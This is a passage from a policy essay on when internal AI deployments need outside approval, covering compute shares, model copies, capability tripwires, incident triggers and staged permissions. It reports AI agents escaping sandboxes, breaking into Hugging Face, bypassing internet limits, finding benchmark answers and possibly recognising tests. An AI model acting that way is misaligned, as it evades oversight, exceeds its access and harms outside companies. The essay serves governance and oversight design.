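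The same problem arises with the figures Anthropic published in September 2026 on how it had divided its research compute during one week in July. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that safety work took about 6 per cent of the compute for AI research and development, and about 12 per cent of the compute for the AI-driven part of that research. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the range as 6 to 12 per cent of the company's computing resources, which would be a larger amount of compute if those resources included the chips that serve customers. A developer can evidently calculate such shares, but a regulator would first have to define the total they are measured against.

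Chips are also an unreliable unit, because new ones are faster. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, treats 100 of Nvidia's B200 chips as very roughly equal to 1,000 older H100s for running models. By that estimate, a developer could replace 150,000 H100s with 15,000 B200s and fall far below a limit of 100,000 chips. It would be safer to set the limit in operations per second at a specified numerical precision, since chips do more operations at lower precision.

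If the rule used a monthly average, the developer could run the project on all 500,000 chips for three days and report a share of 10 per cent. A limit on the peak as well as the average would prevent this.

### Adding up related projects

An AI rule could address splitting by adding together projects under common control, so the four projects of 37,500 chips would count as 150,000. American banking law addresses a similar tactic by making it a crime to break up a cash transaction to keep each part below the reporting limit.

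But the chief executive ultimately controls every project in a company, so a literal reading would combine all of them and put the developer permanently over the limit. A workable rule would combine projects that share an unreleased model, exchange results or help build the same successor. It could also combine projects that one manager below the chief executive directs. The developer should have to show that two such projects are separate, since it knows far more about them than an official does.

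If a developer rents its chips, the company that provides them already has some of the evidence. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what cloud companies and other compute providers could tell a regulator. Providers could probably use their billing records and basic technical data about hardware use to tell whether a job is large-scale training or inference, and how much compute it has used, without looking at the customer's code or data.

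Compute providers could not learn much about what a job is for. Heim and colleagues say that checking details such as the training data is not currently possible without direct access to the customer's code and data. So a provider could report four large inference jobs without knowing that they belonged together. If the developer rented from several providers, someone would also have to add up their reports.

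Some developers run their own data centres, and Heim and colleagues argue that a company should not escape the rules by classing its compute as internal. The hypothetical developer owns all its chips, so if it were exempt, it would be the only source of information about them.

A regulator would therefore need more access than existing compute rules have required. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that regulating compute in general is more intrusive than watching for large training runs, because officials must learn something about how the compute is used. It still expects some broader form of compute governance to become necessary. The intrusion is easier to justify for a handful of companies with tens of thousands of chips than for every customer of a cloud provider.

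### How many copies the chips can run

A limit on chips is an indirect limit on how much AI work a project can do. A more direct measure is the number of copies running at once. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Multiplying the number of chips by the tokens each chip produces per second gives the project's total output, and dividing that by the output of one copy gives the number of copies:

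copies = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per copy.

Suppose each of the 150,000 chips produces 100 tokens a second and each copy works at 50 tokens a second. Together the chips produce 15 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies. If engineers then improve the software so that each chip produces 200 tokens a second, the same chips can run 600,000 copies. The project still uses 30 per cent of the fleet, so the increase does not affect either compute trigger.

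The same improvement could help a developer avoid the rule from the start. A project that uses 90,000 chips, or 18 per cent of the fleet, stays below both limits. It runs 180,000 copies before the improvement and 360,000 afterwards, which is more than the 300,000 in the original plan that needed consent.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, calls the number of copies of a model that can run at once a key parameter for AI governance, because it affects how much a new model can change the world on the day it is ready. He cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a frontier model could run millions of copies of it. Ord explains that this number could fall, because a model that needs 100 times as much inference compute per task to reach its full ability can handle only 1 per cent as many tasks at once on the same chips.

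A simple count of copies would be a poor measure of this. In the example, the chips produce about 1.3 trillion tokens a day, enough for 1.3 million research tasks at a million tokens each, or about 13,000 if the copies think 100 times longer about each task. The number of copies could be 300,000 in both cases, since each copy would take longer per task. Doing fewer tasks better could make the deployment more or less dangerous, depending on the tasks.

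Lowering a compute limit as efficiency improves is one way to keep it useful. Aguirre cites a study in which the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the compute needed to run a language model of a given ability fell as fast, a limit of 100,000 chips would have to drop to 40,000 after one year and 16,000 after two to allow the same number of copies. Efficiency may improve faster or slower for language models, so the rule should lower the limit based on measured improvements instead of a fixed schedule.

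Developers can already make some of these measurements. Raj reports that Anthropic had around 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026. A legal definition would have to cover all of a developer's platforms, or the developer could move agents to one that nobody counted.

### What training thresholds leave out

Existing laws instead set thresholds based on the compute used to train a model. This is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and includes later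 fine-tuning in the total. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 also used 10^26 for its main reporting requirement, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

These triggers are all absolute amounts. Neither the two laws nor the revoked order bases a duty on the share of a developer's capacity that one project uses.

Training compute has advantages as a first filter. Pistillo and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate it before training and an outsider can verify it afterwards. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies. But training compute is fixed once training ends. If the hypothetical model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, it crosses both legal thresholds whether the developer runs it on ten chips or 150,000. A law with a training threshold can still regulate use, as SB 53 does by requiring summaries of risk from internal use, but a larger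 deployment does not trigger further approval.

A model can also stay below the threshold and become powerful anyway. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes four ways this can happen, which Pistillo and Villalobos had identified earlier. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model, or use far more compute than usual to run one. The last method needs no additional training compute. Ansari compared the EU threshold, the revoked American order and Britain's non-statutory code, and found that none attached an obligation to inference.

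Ord's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in inference is worth about a fivefold increase in training. Suppose a model took 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the European threshold, and its developer uses 10,000 times the normal amount of inference. Those four tenfold increases would make the model perform as though its training had taken about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about 60 times the European threshold, but the model would still legally fall below it.

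Such a large gain is not always possible. Ord says that many techniques reach a plateau beyond which extra inference does not help, though developers were raising the plateau quickly when he wrote. OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that extra inference also makes every interaction more expensive, so this way around the threshold may be uneconomic. The expense should discourage a company with millions of customers more than a developer that wants very good answers to a few research questions, so evasion seems most likely in internal deployment.

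*Defending Compute Thresholds* recommends converting the excess inference into equivalent training compute and adding it to the total. Ord sees a serious difficulty with any such change, because current thresholds classify models, while the new one would depend on how someone used the model, which is harder to govern. Pistillo and colleagues add that developers rarely publish data about inference, and that researchers know less about how it relates to capability than they do for training compute.

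Ord's objection is weaker against a consent rule for deployments. The approvers would already be deciding about a particular use, and the developer would have to submit a plan stating how many chips it wanted and for how long. A threshold in the plan could cover inference compute directly, without it being converted into training compute. Regulating the developer instead of the model would also avoid the difficulty.

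### Limits on running a model as well as training it

Aguirre proposes two limits on compute as part of a plan to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Countries that host AI systems would cap the total compute that goes into any model's output at 10^27 FLOP, and the rate at which a model runs at 10^20 FLOP per second. Developers would have to report the compute used for any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second. They would first submit good-faith estimates every three months and later add cryptographic proof. Hardware could help enforce the caps, for instance through licences that allow a set amount of use before the developer needs new permission.

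The caps are prohibitions, so they go further than a trigger that requires consent. But the same numbers could serve as triggers, and they cover some of what training thresholds miss. Aguirre estimates that 1,000 H100 chips can perform about 10^18 FLOP per second when running a model, so the cap would correspond to about 100,000 H100s. If the hypothetical developer's 150,000 chips are H100s, its research project runs at 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP per second, 50% above the cap.

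That result depends on treating all the copies as one system. In the earlier example, each copy used half a chip, or about 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second, which is 1/2,000 of even the reporting threshold. Aguirre describes an AI system as connected neural networks and other software, which suggests that copies working together on a successor should count as one system. A developer would have good reason to argue that they are separate. A regulator would face the same problem as with split projects, and could again check whether the copies exchange results.

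The cap on total compute can also miss gains from extra inference. If the model that needed 10^24 FLOP to train uses 10^15 for an ordinary answer, an answer with 10,000 times as much inference uses 10^19. That adds only a hundred-thousandth of the training compute to the total, even though the model may perform like one with hundreds of times the training. If the total instead included the inference for all the model's answers, the hypothetical project would use up 10^27 FLOP in about 77 days at full speed, regardless of what it was doing. The conversion in *Defending Compute Thresholds* handles extra inference better because it accounts for how much that inference improves the model.

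Aguirre acknowledges that any compute limit will become harder to maintain. Faster hardware will make smaller clusters subject to the rules, and better algorithms may require lower limits or make compute largely irrelevant. He still favours starting with compute because officials can measure it and only a few large companies would have to cooperate at first. His argument is reasonable for a temporary backstop but weaker for a permanent rule, since nobody knows how quickly the limits would go out of date.

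### People moved and work handed to AI

A rule could also require review when a developer reassigns a large share of its staff to one project. For example, a developer with 2,000 researchers might move 500 of them to an unannounced model. A shift of that size shows that managers have changed their priorities, and it is hard to conceal because 500 people know about it.

This trigger would stop working as AI took over the research. If a later project needed only 50 people, it would involve 2.5 per cent of the staff instead of 25 per cent, even though it might be more powerful and would have fewer potential whistleblowers. It would make more sense to require review when people stop doing certain jobs, such as checking training code or deciding which experiments to run. Forethought wants employees to keep their influence over development even after AI can replace them, and a review at that point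 would give someone a chance to object before employees lost that influence.

The other version measures how much work the developer has handed to AI. Anthropic published such a measure in September 2026, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the third of the scale's five levels of AI involvement, AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At the fourth, it leads, completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, and it was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

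According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents. It grouped them under 542 headings, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated their level of automation.

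The 26 per cent is therefore self-reported, and Anthropic's own models did the rating. A regulator would also want to know how much weight each task received, since leading the design of a training run matters more than leading a routine software fix. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor its main metrics. This would make the figure more credible if the evaluators could choose tasks and rate them without relying on Claude.

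Anthropic loses little by publishing the number now. If a figure of 25 per cent required it to seek consent, its managers would have a reason to describe a task as close collaboration instead of AI leadership, and the distinction is partly a matter of judgement. The evaluators would need access to the work itself to challenge that description.

A trigger at 25 per cent would have seemed far off in February, but Claude passed that level within six months. An annual check could have missed the entire rise, so a rule-maker would need measurements at least every few months. The percentage also would not change if the developer doubled its research and kept the same division of labour, so the rule-maker would need a count of agents or compute as well.

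Anthropic has published these percentages, but neither Raj nor Ghaffary reports any approval at the company that depends on them. The published accounts describe no rule that would require anyone's agreement if, for example, the share that Claude leads rose from 26 per cent to 50. A developer may still have a private rule that ties sign-off to a share of its chips or its work.

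## Triggers set by capability, by use and by incident

A limit on chips applies equally to a model that drafts letters and one that can break into a power company's computers. To distinguish between them, a rule must be based on what the model can do, how someone plans to use it, or what has already gone wrong. These are all harder to measure than chips, and currently the developer usually measures them.

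### The parts of a tripwire

A tripwire is a trigger tied to a capability or an event, with both the trigger and the required response stated in advance. It has four parts: a condition, a test for that condition, someone to judge the results, and a response. For the invented developer, the condition might be that the new model can finish a month-long AI research project without help. The test might be 20 projects that human researchers have already completed. The company's safety team might judge the results, and the response might be a limit of 1,000 copies until an outside body agrees to more.

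A fault in any part can defeat the rule. If the safety team reports to the executive who wants the project, it may read a borderline result generously. If the rule requires only suitable measures in response, almost anything the developer does will satisfy it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that what a frontier system can do depends on its prompts, tools and surrounding software. A tripwire should therefore specify which tools the model has during the test, or a developer could test it with fewer tools than its own staff will give it.

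METR proposed company policies of this kind in 2023. Holden Karnofsky set out the reasoning in two papers for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* and *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. Under such a policy, a developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model gains a particular dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does, and the promise requires little of the developer until then.

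### What companies have promised

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the published policies of 12 companies as they stood in December 2025. Nine contained capability thresholds, most often for help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

Nine policies also gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions for halting deployment but, by METR's count, none for halting development. If "deployment" in such a policy means release to customers, the invented developer could run its model in-house on 150,000 chips without violating the policy.

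The promised responses vary too. Meta's policy was to stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. Amazon's policy called for the development team to apply appropriate safeguards. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "High" level must have adequate safeguards before release, while one that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The Critical level is therefore more relevant to internal deployment.

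These promises have some legal force. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes its thresholds and to comply with it, but the developer chooses the thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes slightly further. Companies that sign it must set measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. In May 2026, OpenAI released a separate framework for its legal duties and said that the Preparedness Framework also includes internal practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). Presumably the company could drop those practices without breaking SB 53.

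### How OpenAI handled Astra

OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity became relevant in August 2026, while the company was developing a model called GPT-6 Astra. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

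OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It also planned to have government agencies and some safety organisations test the model.

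Eleven days later, many training and testing jobs had still not resumed, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company estimated that monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much inference compute as the work it monitored.

On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100 per cent on a public test of its ability to exploit known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that Astra had already encountered the problems, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra far outperformed OpenAI's previous model and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also had it attack a well-defended browser and operating system, and it broke through the protections of both.

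In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the release began on 3 September, with the most advanced cyber functions limited at first to a small group of testers.

The tripwire made some difference. OpenAI restricted its own work on an unreleased model, used much compute on monitoring, and told the public about a danger that outsiders could not have seen. But it is hard to tell how much of the delay the tripwire caused, because OpenAI was also responding to a July attack by its own agents on another company.

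Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached the Critical level. OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. It restarted a large training run on 28 August. Four days later, it declared both that the model had reached the Critical level and that the safeguards were adequate. OpenAI had imposed the restrictions specific to Astra in response to the warning on 7 August, and the formal finding did not stop any work that it still wanted to do.

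OpenAI wrote the condition, ran the decisive tests, judged the results and chose the response. Its accounts mention outside testers but nobody outside the company who had to agree. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company's Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Both bodies belong to OpenAI. The company can also change the rule. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

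### How sure to be before acting

OpenAI acted on 7 August because it could not rule out the dangerous capability, and declared on 1 September that it had found enough evidence of it. If the framework had used the second standard of proof, requiring OpenAI to act only once the capability had been shown, Astra's developers could have worked for the 25 days in between without the extra controls.

The right standard depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, W the cost of unnecessary precautions, and H the harm that precautions would prevent if the model is dangerous. The developer should take precautions when the expected harm is greater than the expected waste:

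p × H > (1 − p) × W, which is the same as p > W ÷ (W + H).

Suppose precautions cost $1 billion and a dangerous model would do $19 billion of damage without them. The developer should then take precautions if the probability that the model is dangerous is above about 5 per cent. Waiting until it was 95 per cent sure would make sense only if the precautions cost almost as much as the damage they prevented. For a model that might attack hospitals or banks, it is clearly better to require precautions whenever the developer cannot rule out the danger.

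A capability trigger is hard to apply in practice because ruling out an ability takes a great deal of testing. If a model fails at a certain attack 20 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 failures in a row. Even a 1 per cent success rate would matter at large scale. If a developer ran 300,000 copies and each made one independent attempt, about 3,000 could succeed.

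A strict reading of "cannot rule out" could keep the trigger permanently active, and staff would learn to treat it as routine. A loose reading would let a developer rule out a danger after a few easy tests. The rule should state in advance what evidence is enough, for example by specifying how many attempts testers must make, which tools the model must have, and whether outside experts must do the testing.

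### Tests that models outgrow or recognise

Some conditions are beyond the range of current tests. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A month-long research project takes a person about 160 working hours, ten times that limit. The hypothetical developer therefore could not use METR's existing tasks to tell whether its model had met the condition suggested earlier.

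The estimates can also change after they are published. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. A 12-hour estimate could have fallen to 9.6 hours, so a ten-hour trigger would have covered that model before the correction but not after it. A rule-maker could reduce this problem by setting the trigger well below the level that causes concern, although a larger number of harmless models would then need review.

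A model that recognises a test is harder to allow for. After the July attack, OpenAI gave its models very difficult tasks along with a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests that simulated the original evaluation, and Astra never did. Astra may be much better behaved, or it may have been better at recognising the test, and the result alone cannot show which.

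Models sometimes work out where their tasks come from. During a training run in September 2026, an OpenAI agent guessed that its question belonged to a published benchmark called BrowseComp and searched a stored copy for the answer, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI now recommends that developers track how often models recognise tests and set levels of recognition that would block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Test recognition is a sensible tripwire in its own right, because the other capability and behaviour tripwires become much less reliable once a model recognises most of its tests.

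### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

A tripwire can also fail because the company no longer wants to carry out the response. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. That month, Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

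Anthropic's reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models while its rivals raced ahead. The new policy adds the worry that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace.

Chris Painter of METR replied in the same article that the company was giving up something useful. Under the old policy, a dangerous capability could temporarily halt development. He feared that without a fixed threshold, danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that triggered an alarm.

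Anthropic is right that a pause by one company may achieve little. But the change adds a second condition, the size of Anthropic's lead, which Anthropic also judges. Leads at the frontier are so short that a company there could nearly always claim its own was too small. A promise with that exception would rarely apply during a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

Companies have paused even without such a pledge. OpenAI did so twice in 2026, and Anthropic stopped some of its training that summer, as Kahn noted in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* (2026). But these pauses were temporary, and the companies chose when to end them.

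An agreement between companies would answer Anthropic's objection better than a return to separate promises. In late 2026 OpenAI proposed shared thresholds at which developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, the proposal did not specify the exact threshold or how a developer would pass the check.

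### Incidents as triggers

An incident can reveal a danger that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that some staff were using internally. The model failed in ways that tests before deployment had missed, so OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. An incident trigger takes effect only after something has gone wrong, so it suits harms that people can repair.

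The most serious case so far began with a cyber evaluation at OpenAI. On 27 June 2026 a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In July, agents running an evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and reached customer accounts at other companies.

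OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards) of the latest models it intended to release. Fortune described this as the first time OpenAI had paused any development because of safety concerns. OpenAI itself decided to pause and when to resume, and did not mention any outside approval in its announcement.

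The company then wrote a rule for the kind of decision its staff had faced in June. When the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule applies the "cannot rule out" standard to incidents and is much stricter than leaving the decision to whoever is on call.

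On 20 September, however, an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were confused about whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. If the new rule covers that kind of alert, they took five times as long as the rule allows.

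OpenAI then went further than it had in July and paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools. The Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) links the decision to agents that behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer, but OpenAI's own report gives the incident of 20 September as the reason. In its safety case, the structured argument that the training was acceptably safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded.

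Before ending the pause, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and carry out more security testing. For the testing, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. They found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the internet, which the company says it fixed. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that training and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. The wider pause lasted less than 11 days because OpenAI first stopped only the affected run, which it decided never to resume.

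OpenAI told the public about the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI set the conditions for the restart and tested whether it had met them. Nothing in these accounts suggests that METR or Redwood had to approve it.

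An outside approver would have been most useful at that point. The pause had already stopped the activity, so giving METR or a government institute a few more days to repeat the tests would have added little danger. The invented developer could likewise agree to stop its research copies at once if they gain unauthorised access to an outside system, and to restart them only when an independent examiner has confirmed the repair.

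An incident trigger also depends on someone reporting the incident. OpenAI acknowledged in September that it had not disclosed that its agents had written to outside websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that outside researchers had found about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI has since introduced a framework for disclosing such incidents.

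Few governments have a dependable way to learn of AI incidents. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. If every report led to a long halt, developers would have a reason to hide incidents. A rule should therefore penalise concealment more heavily than the incident, and require logs that the developer cannot alter.

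### Uses where a failure could do grave harm

A trigger can instead depend on what the AI will be used for. Suppose a power company lets an older, cheaper model switch parts of the grid on and off. A mistake could cut power to a hospital, but the model needs only a few chips and is far below any company's capability threshold, so triggers based on computing power or capability would not apply. A use trigger would apply without anyone first having to measure the model's general ability.

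The European Union's AI Act sets triggers by use in its high-risk category. The category includes AI that forms part of the safety controls for electricity, gas, water or road traffic, and AI that decides which emergency patients to treat first. It also covers AI in certain products that already need an outside safety check, such as many medical devices. Companies that build high-risk systems have duties whether they sell them or use them themselves.

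An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties, National Law Review reported in July 2026. The rules for the listed uses will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Until then, a European power company does not have to meet the high-risk rules before giving a model control of its switches, although other safety laws may restrict this.

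Even when the duties apply, they will seldom require outside consent. For electricity and most other listed uses, the company that builds the system will check its own compliance. The Act also requires that people be able to oversee and stop the system. The World Internet Conference similarly recommends that, where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, people be able to take over, reduce what the system does, undo its changes or shut it down.

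The condition in a use trigger needs to be defined as carefully as a capability threshold. A hospital might start with a model that only suggests which patients to see first. Busy staff might accept its suggestions without reading them, and managers might later remove the approval step because nobody was using it. The model would then have gained control over patients' treatment without anyone having proposed it. A better rule would require a new review whenever the system is allowed to act without a person's confirmation, even if its official purpose stays the same.

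A list of uses also leaves out any use its drafters did not think of. The EU's high-risk list does not include AI research, so the hypothetical developer's project would not meet this trigger, even if the copies could rewrite the software that monitors them. A rule-maker could cover this case by adding control over an AI developer's own safety systems to the list, alongside power grids and hospitals.

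## Permission in stages, and technology that enforces it

Once a deployment has met a trigger, the approvers can let the developer start with a few chips and allow more as evidence comes in, instead of accepting or refusing the whole plan. This is called staged authorisation. It suits frontier AI because some faults appear only when a model does real work, and a small deployment can reveal them while there is less damage to repair. But it works only if the developer stops at each limit, and researchers have proposed ways to enforce the limits through the chips themselves.

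### A ladder for 150,000 chips

The invented developer wants 150,000 of its 500,000 chips for a new model that will do AI research. Under a staged permission, it might begin with 1 per cent of its chips, then move to 5, 15 and finally 30 per cent. At each of the first three stages, the model would work for 30 days while people watched for faults. The approvers would then have 14 days to review the record, and the model would continue at the same scale until they decided.

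| Stage | Share of chips | Chips | Copies | First day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 5% | 25,000 | 50,000 | 44 |
| 3 | 15% | 75,000 | 150,000 | 88 |
| 4 | 30% | 150,000 | 300,000 | 132 |

The table assumes two copies per chip, as in the earlier example. Each of the three increases takes 44 days, so the developer reaches full scale after 132 days, not counting the wait for the first permission.

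The permission for each stage should cap computing power at a fixed amount instead of a share of a fleet that may grow. It should also specify what evidence the developer needs to advance, such as how many runs people must check and what counts as a serious failure. If the approvers don't set these criteria until the end of the month, the developer can pick whichever measure looks best.

The approver could change as the project grows. A safety team might approve the first stage, and an outside body might decide on the last two. If the approvers miss their deadline, the project should stay at its current stage.

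Each permission should also expire, perhaps after 60 days, which leaves 16 days to spare if a review runs late. When a permission expired, the project would drop back to the previous stage, or stop if it was on the first. The developer would therefore have to make the case for continuing, instead of officials having to make the case for stopping.

Finally, the permission needs to include a way to stop the project and reverse its changes. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) reports that OpenAI has built a system called Control Room that can halt a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so each project team doesn't have to write its own off-switch. But at full scale the invented project would produce about 525 million tokens in 35 seconds, and stopping the copies would not undo what they had already changed. The developer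 would also need a record of every change the copies made, and should not train a successor on their work until the approvers had reviewed that work.

The ladder would lose the project about 101 days of full-scale work. Over 132 days the project would use 4.6 million chip-days, compared with 19.8 million if it had started at full scale. The climb would also take slightly longer than four months, the smallest recent gap between American and Chinese models. The developer would lose less if the waiting chips ran an older model. The approvers could also shorten the climb to 90 days by reviewing the evidence as it arrived and deciding on the thirtieth day of each stage.

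A cap on scale may not be enough, because even the first stage is large. In 30 days, 10,000 copies would do more than 800 years of continuous work, and that might be enough to design a dangerous successor. The ladder should limit what the copies can access as well as how many there are. At first they might only suggest changes to the training code, and a person would decide whether to apply each one. They could be allowed to edit the code directly at a later stage, and giving them control of the monitoring software would need a separate decision.

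### What a quiet month can prove

Suppose that staff thoroughly check 100 runs a day during the first stage, where a run is one copy's attempt at one task. After 30 days they have checked 3,000 runs and found no serious failure. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of so clean a record is (1 − q)^3,000. This falls to 5 per cent when q is about 1 in 1,000:

(1 − 0.001)^3,000 ≈ 0.05.

The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1 in 1,000. In general, the bound after N runs without a failure is roughly 3 ÷ N.

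If each of the 300,000 copies at full scale does one run a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about 300 serious failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 runs are too few to establish that. Staff would need 900,000 clean runs to bring the bound down to one failure a day, and checking them at 100 a day would take almost 25 years.

Automated monitors could check all of the roughly 300,000 runs in the first month. A clean record would then lower the bound on serious failures to 1 in 100,000 runs, or three a day at full scale. This holds only if the monitors catch every serious failure. If they catch half, the bound doubles to six a day. If they cannot detect a certain kind of failure, a clean month gives no evidence about how often it happens.

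Starting small limits the damage mainly when people are slow to notice or fix a fault. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 runs would appear about every ten days in the first stage and three times a day at full scale. If staff caught the first failure at once and stopped the project, there would be only one failure at either scale. If they took five days to trace it, a full-scale deployment would produce about 15 more failures, while the first stage would probably produce none. So the approvers should find out how long staff take to trace a fault before they allow an increase.

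The calculation also assumes that later runs resemble earlier ones. They may not, because the developer will give the copies new tasks and wider access as it gains confidence. A model that recognises a trial might also behave well until the trial ends.

Some failures occur only with many copies, so they may not appear at small scale. Ten thousand copies form about 50 million possible pairs and 300,000 form about 45 billion, so 30 times as many copies make 900 times as many pairs. Most pairs will never interact, but a few that do can cause trouble. Testing one agent alone could not have revealed the message board that OpenAI's agents improvised before the Hugging Face attack.

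Human review can also fail as the project grows. Suppose 1 per cent of runs raise an alert and staff can investigate 500 alerts a day. They will easily handle the 100 a day in the first stage, but they will reach their limit in the second and face 1,500 a day in the third. The approvers could predict this from the alert rate in the first month if the developer had to report it.

Developers can deliberately look for crowd effects. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to contact agents that should be isolated from them. The invented developer could go further and run all 300,000 copies for a day on made-up tasks, in an environment sealed off from real systems. This would use as much compute as the whole first month. It could show whether the copies overwhelmed the monitors, though a day would be too short for problems that build up slowly. The test would also be dangerous if the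 seal was weak, so it should come after the first stage.

### Staged releases from GPT-2 to Astra

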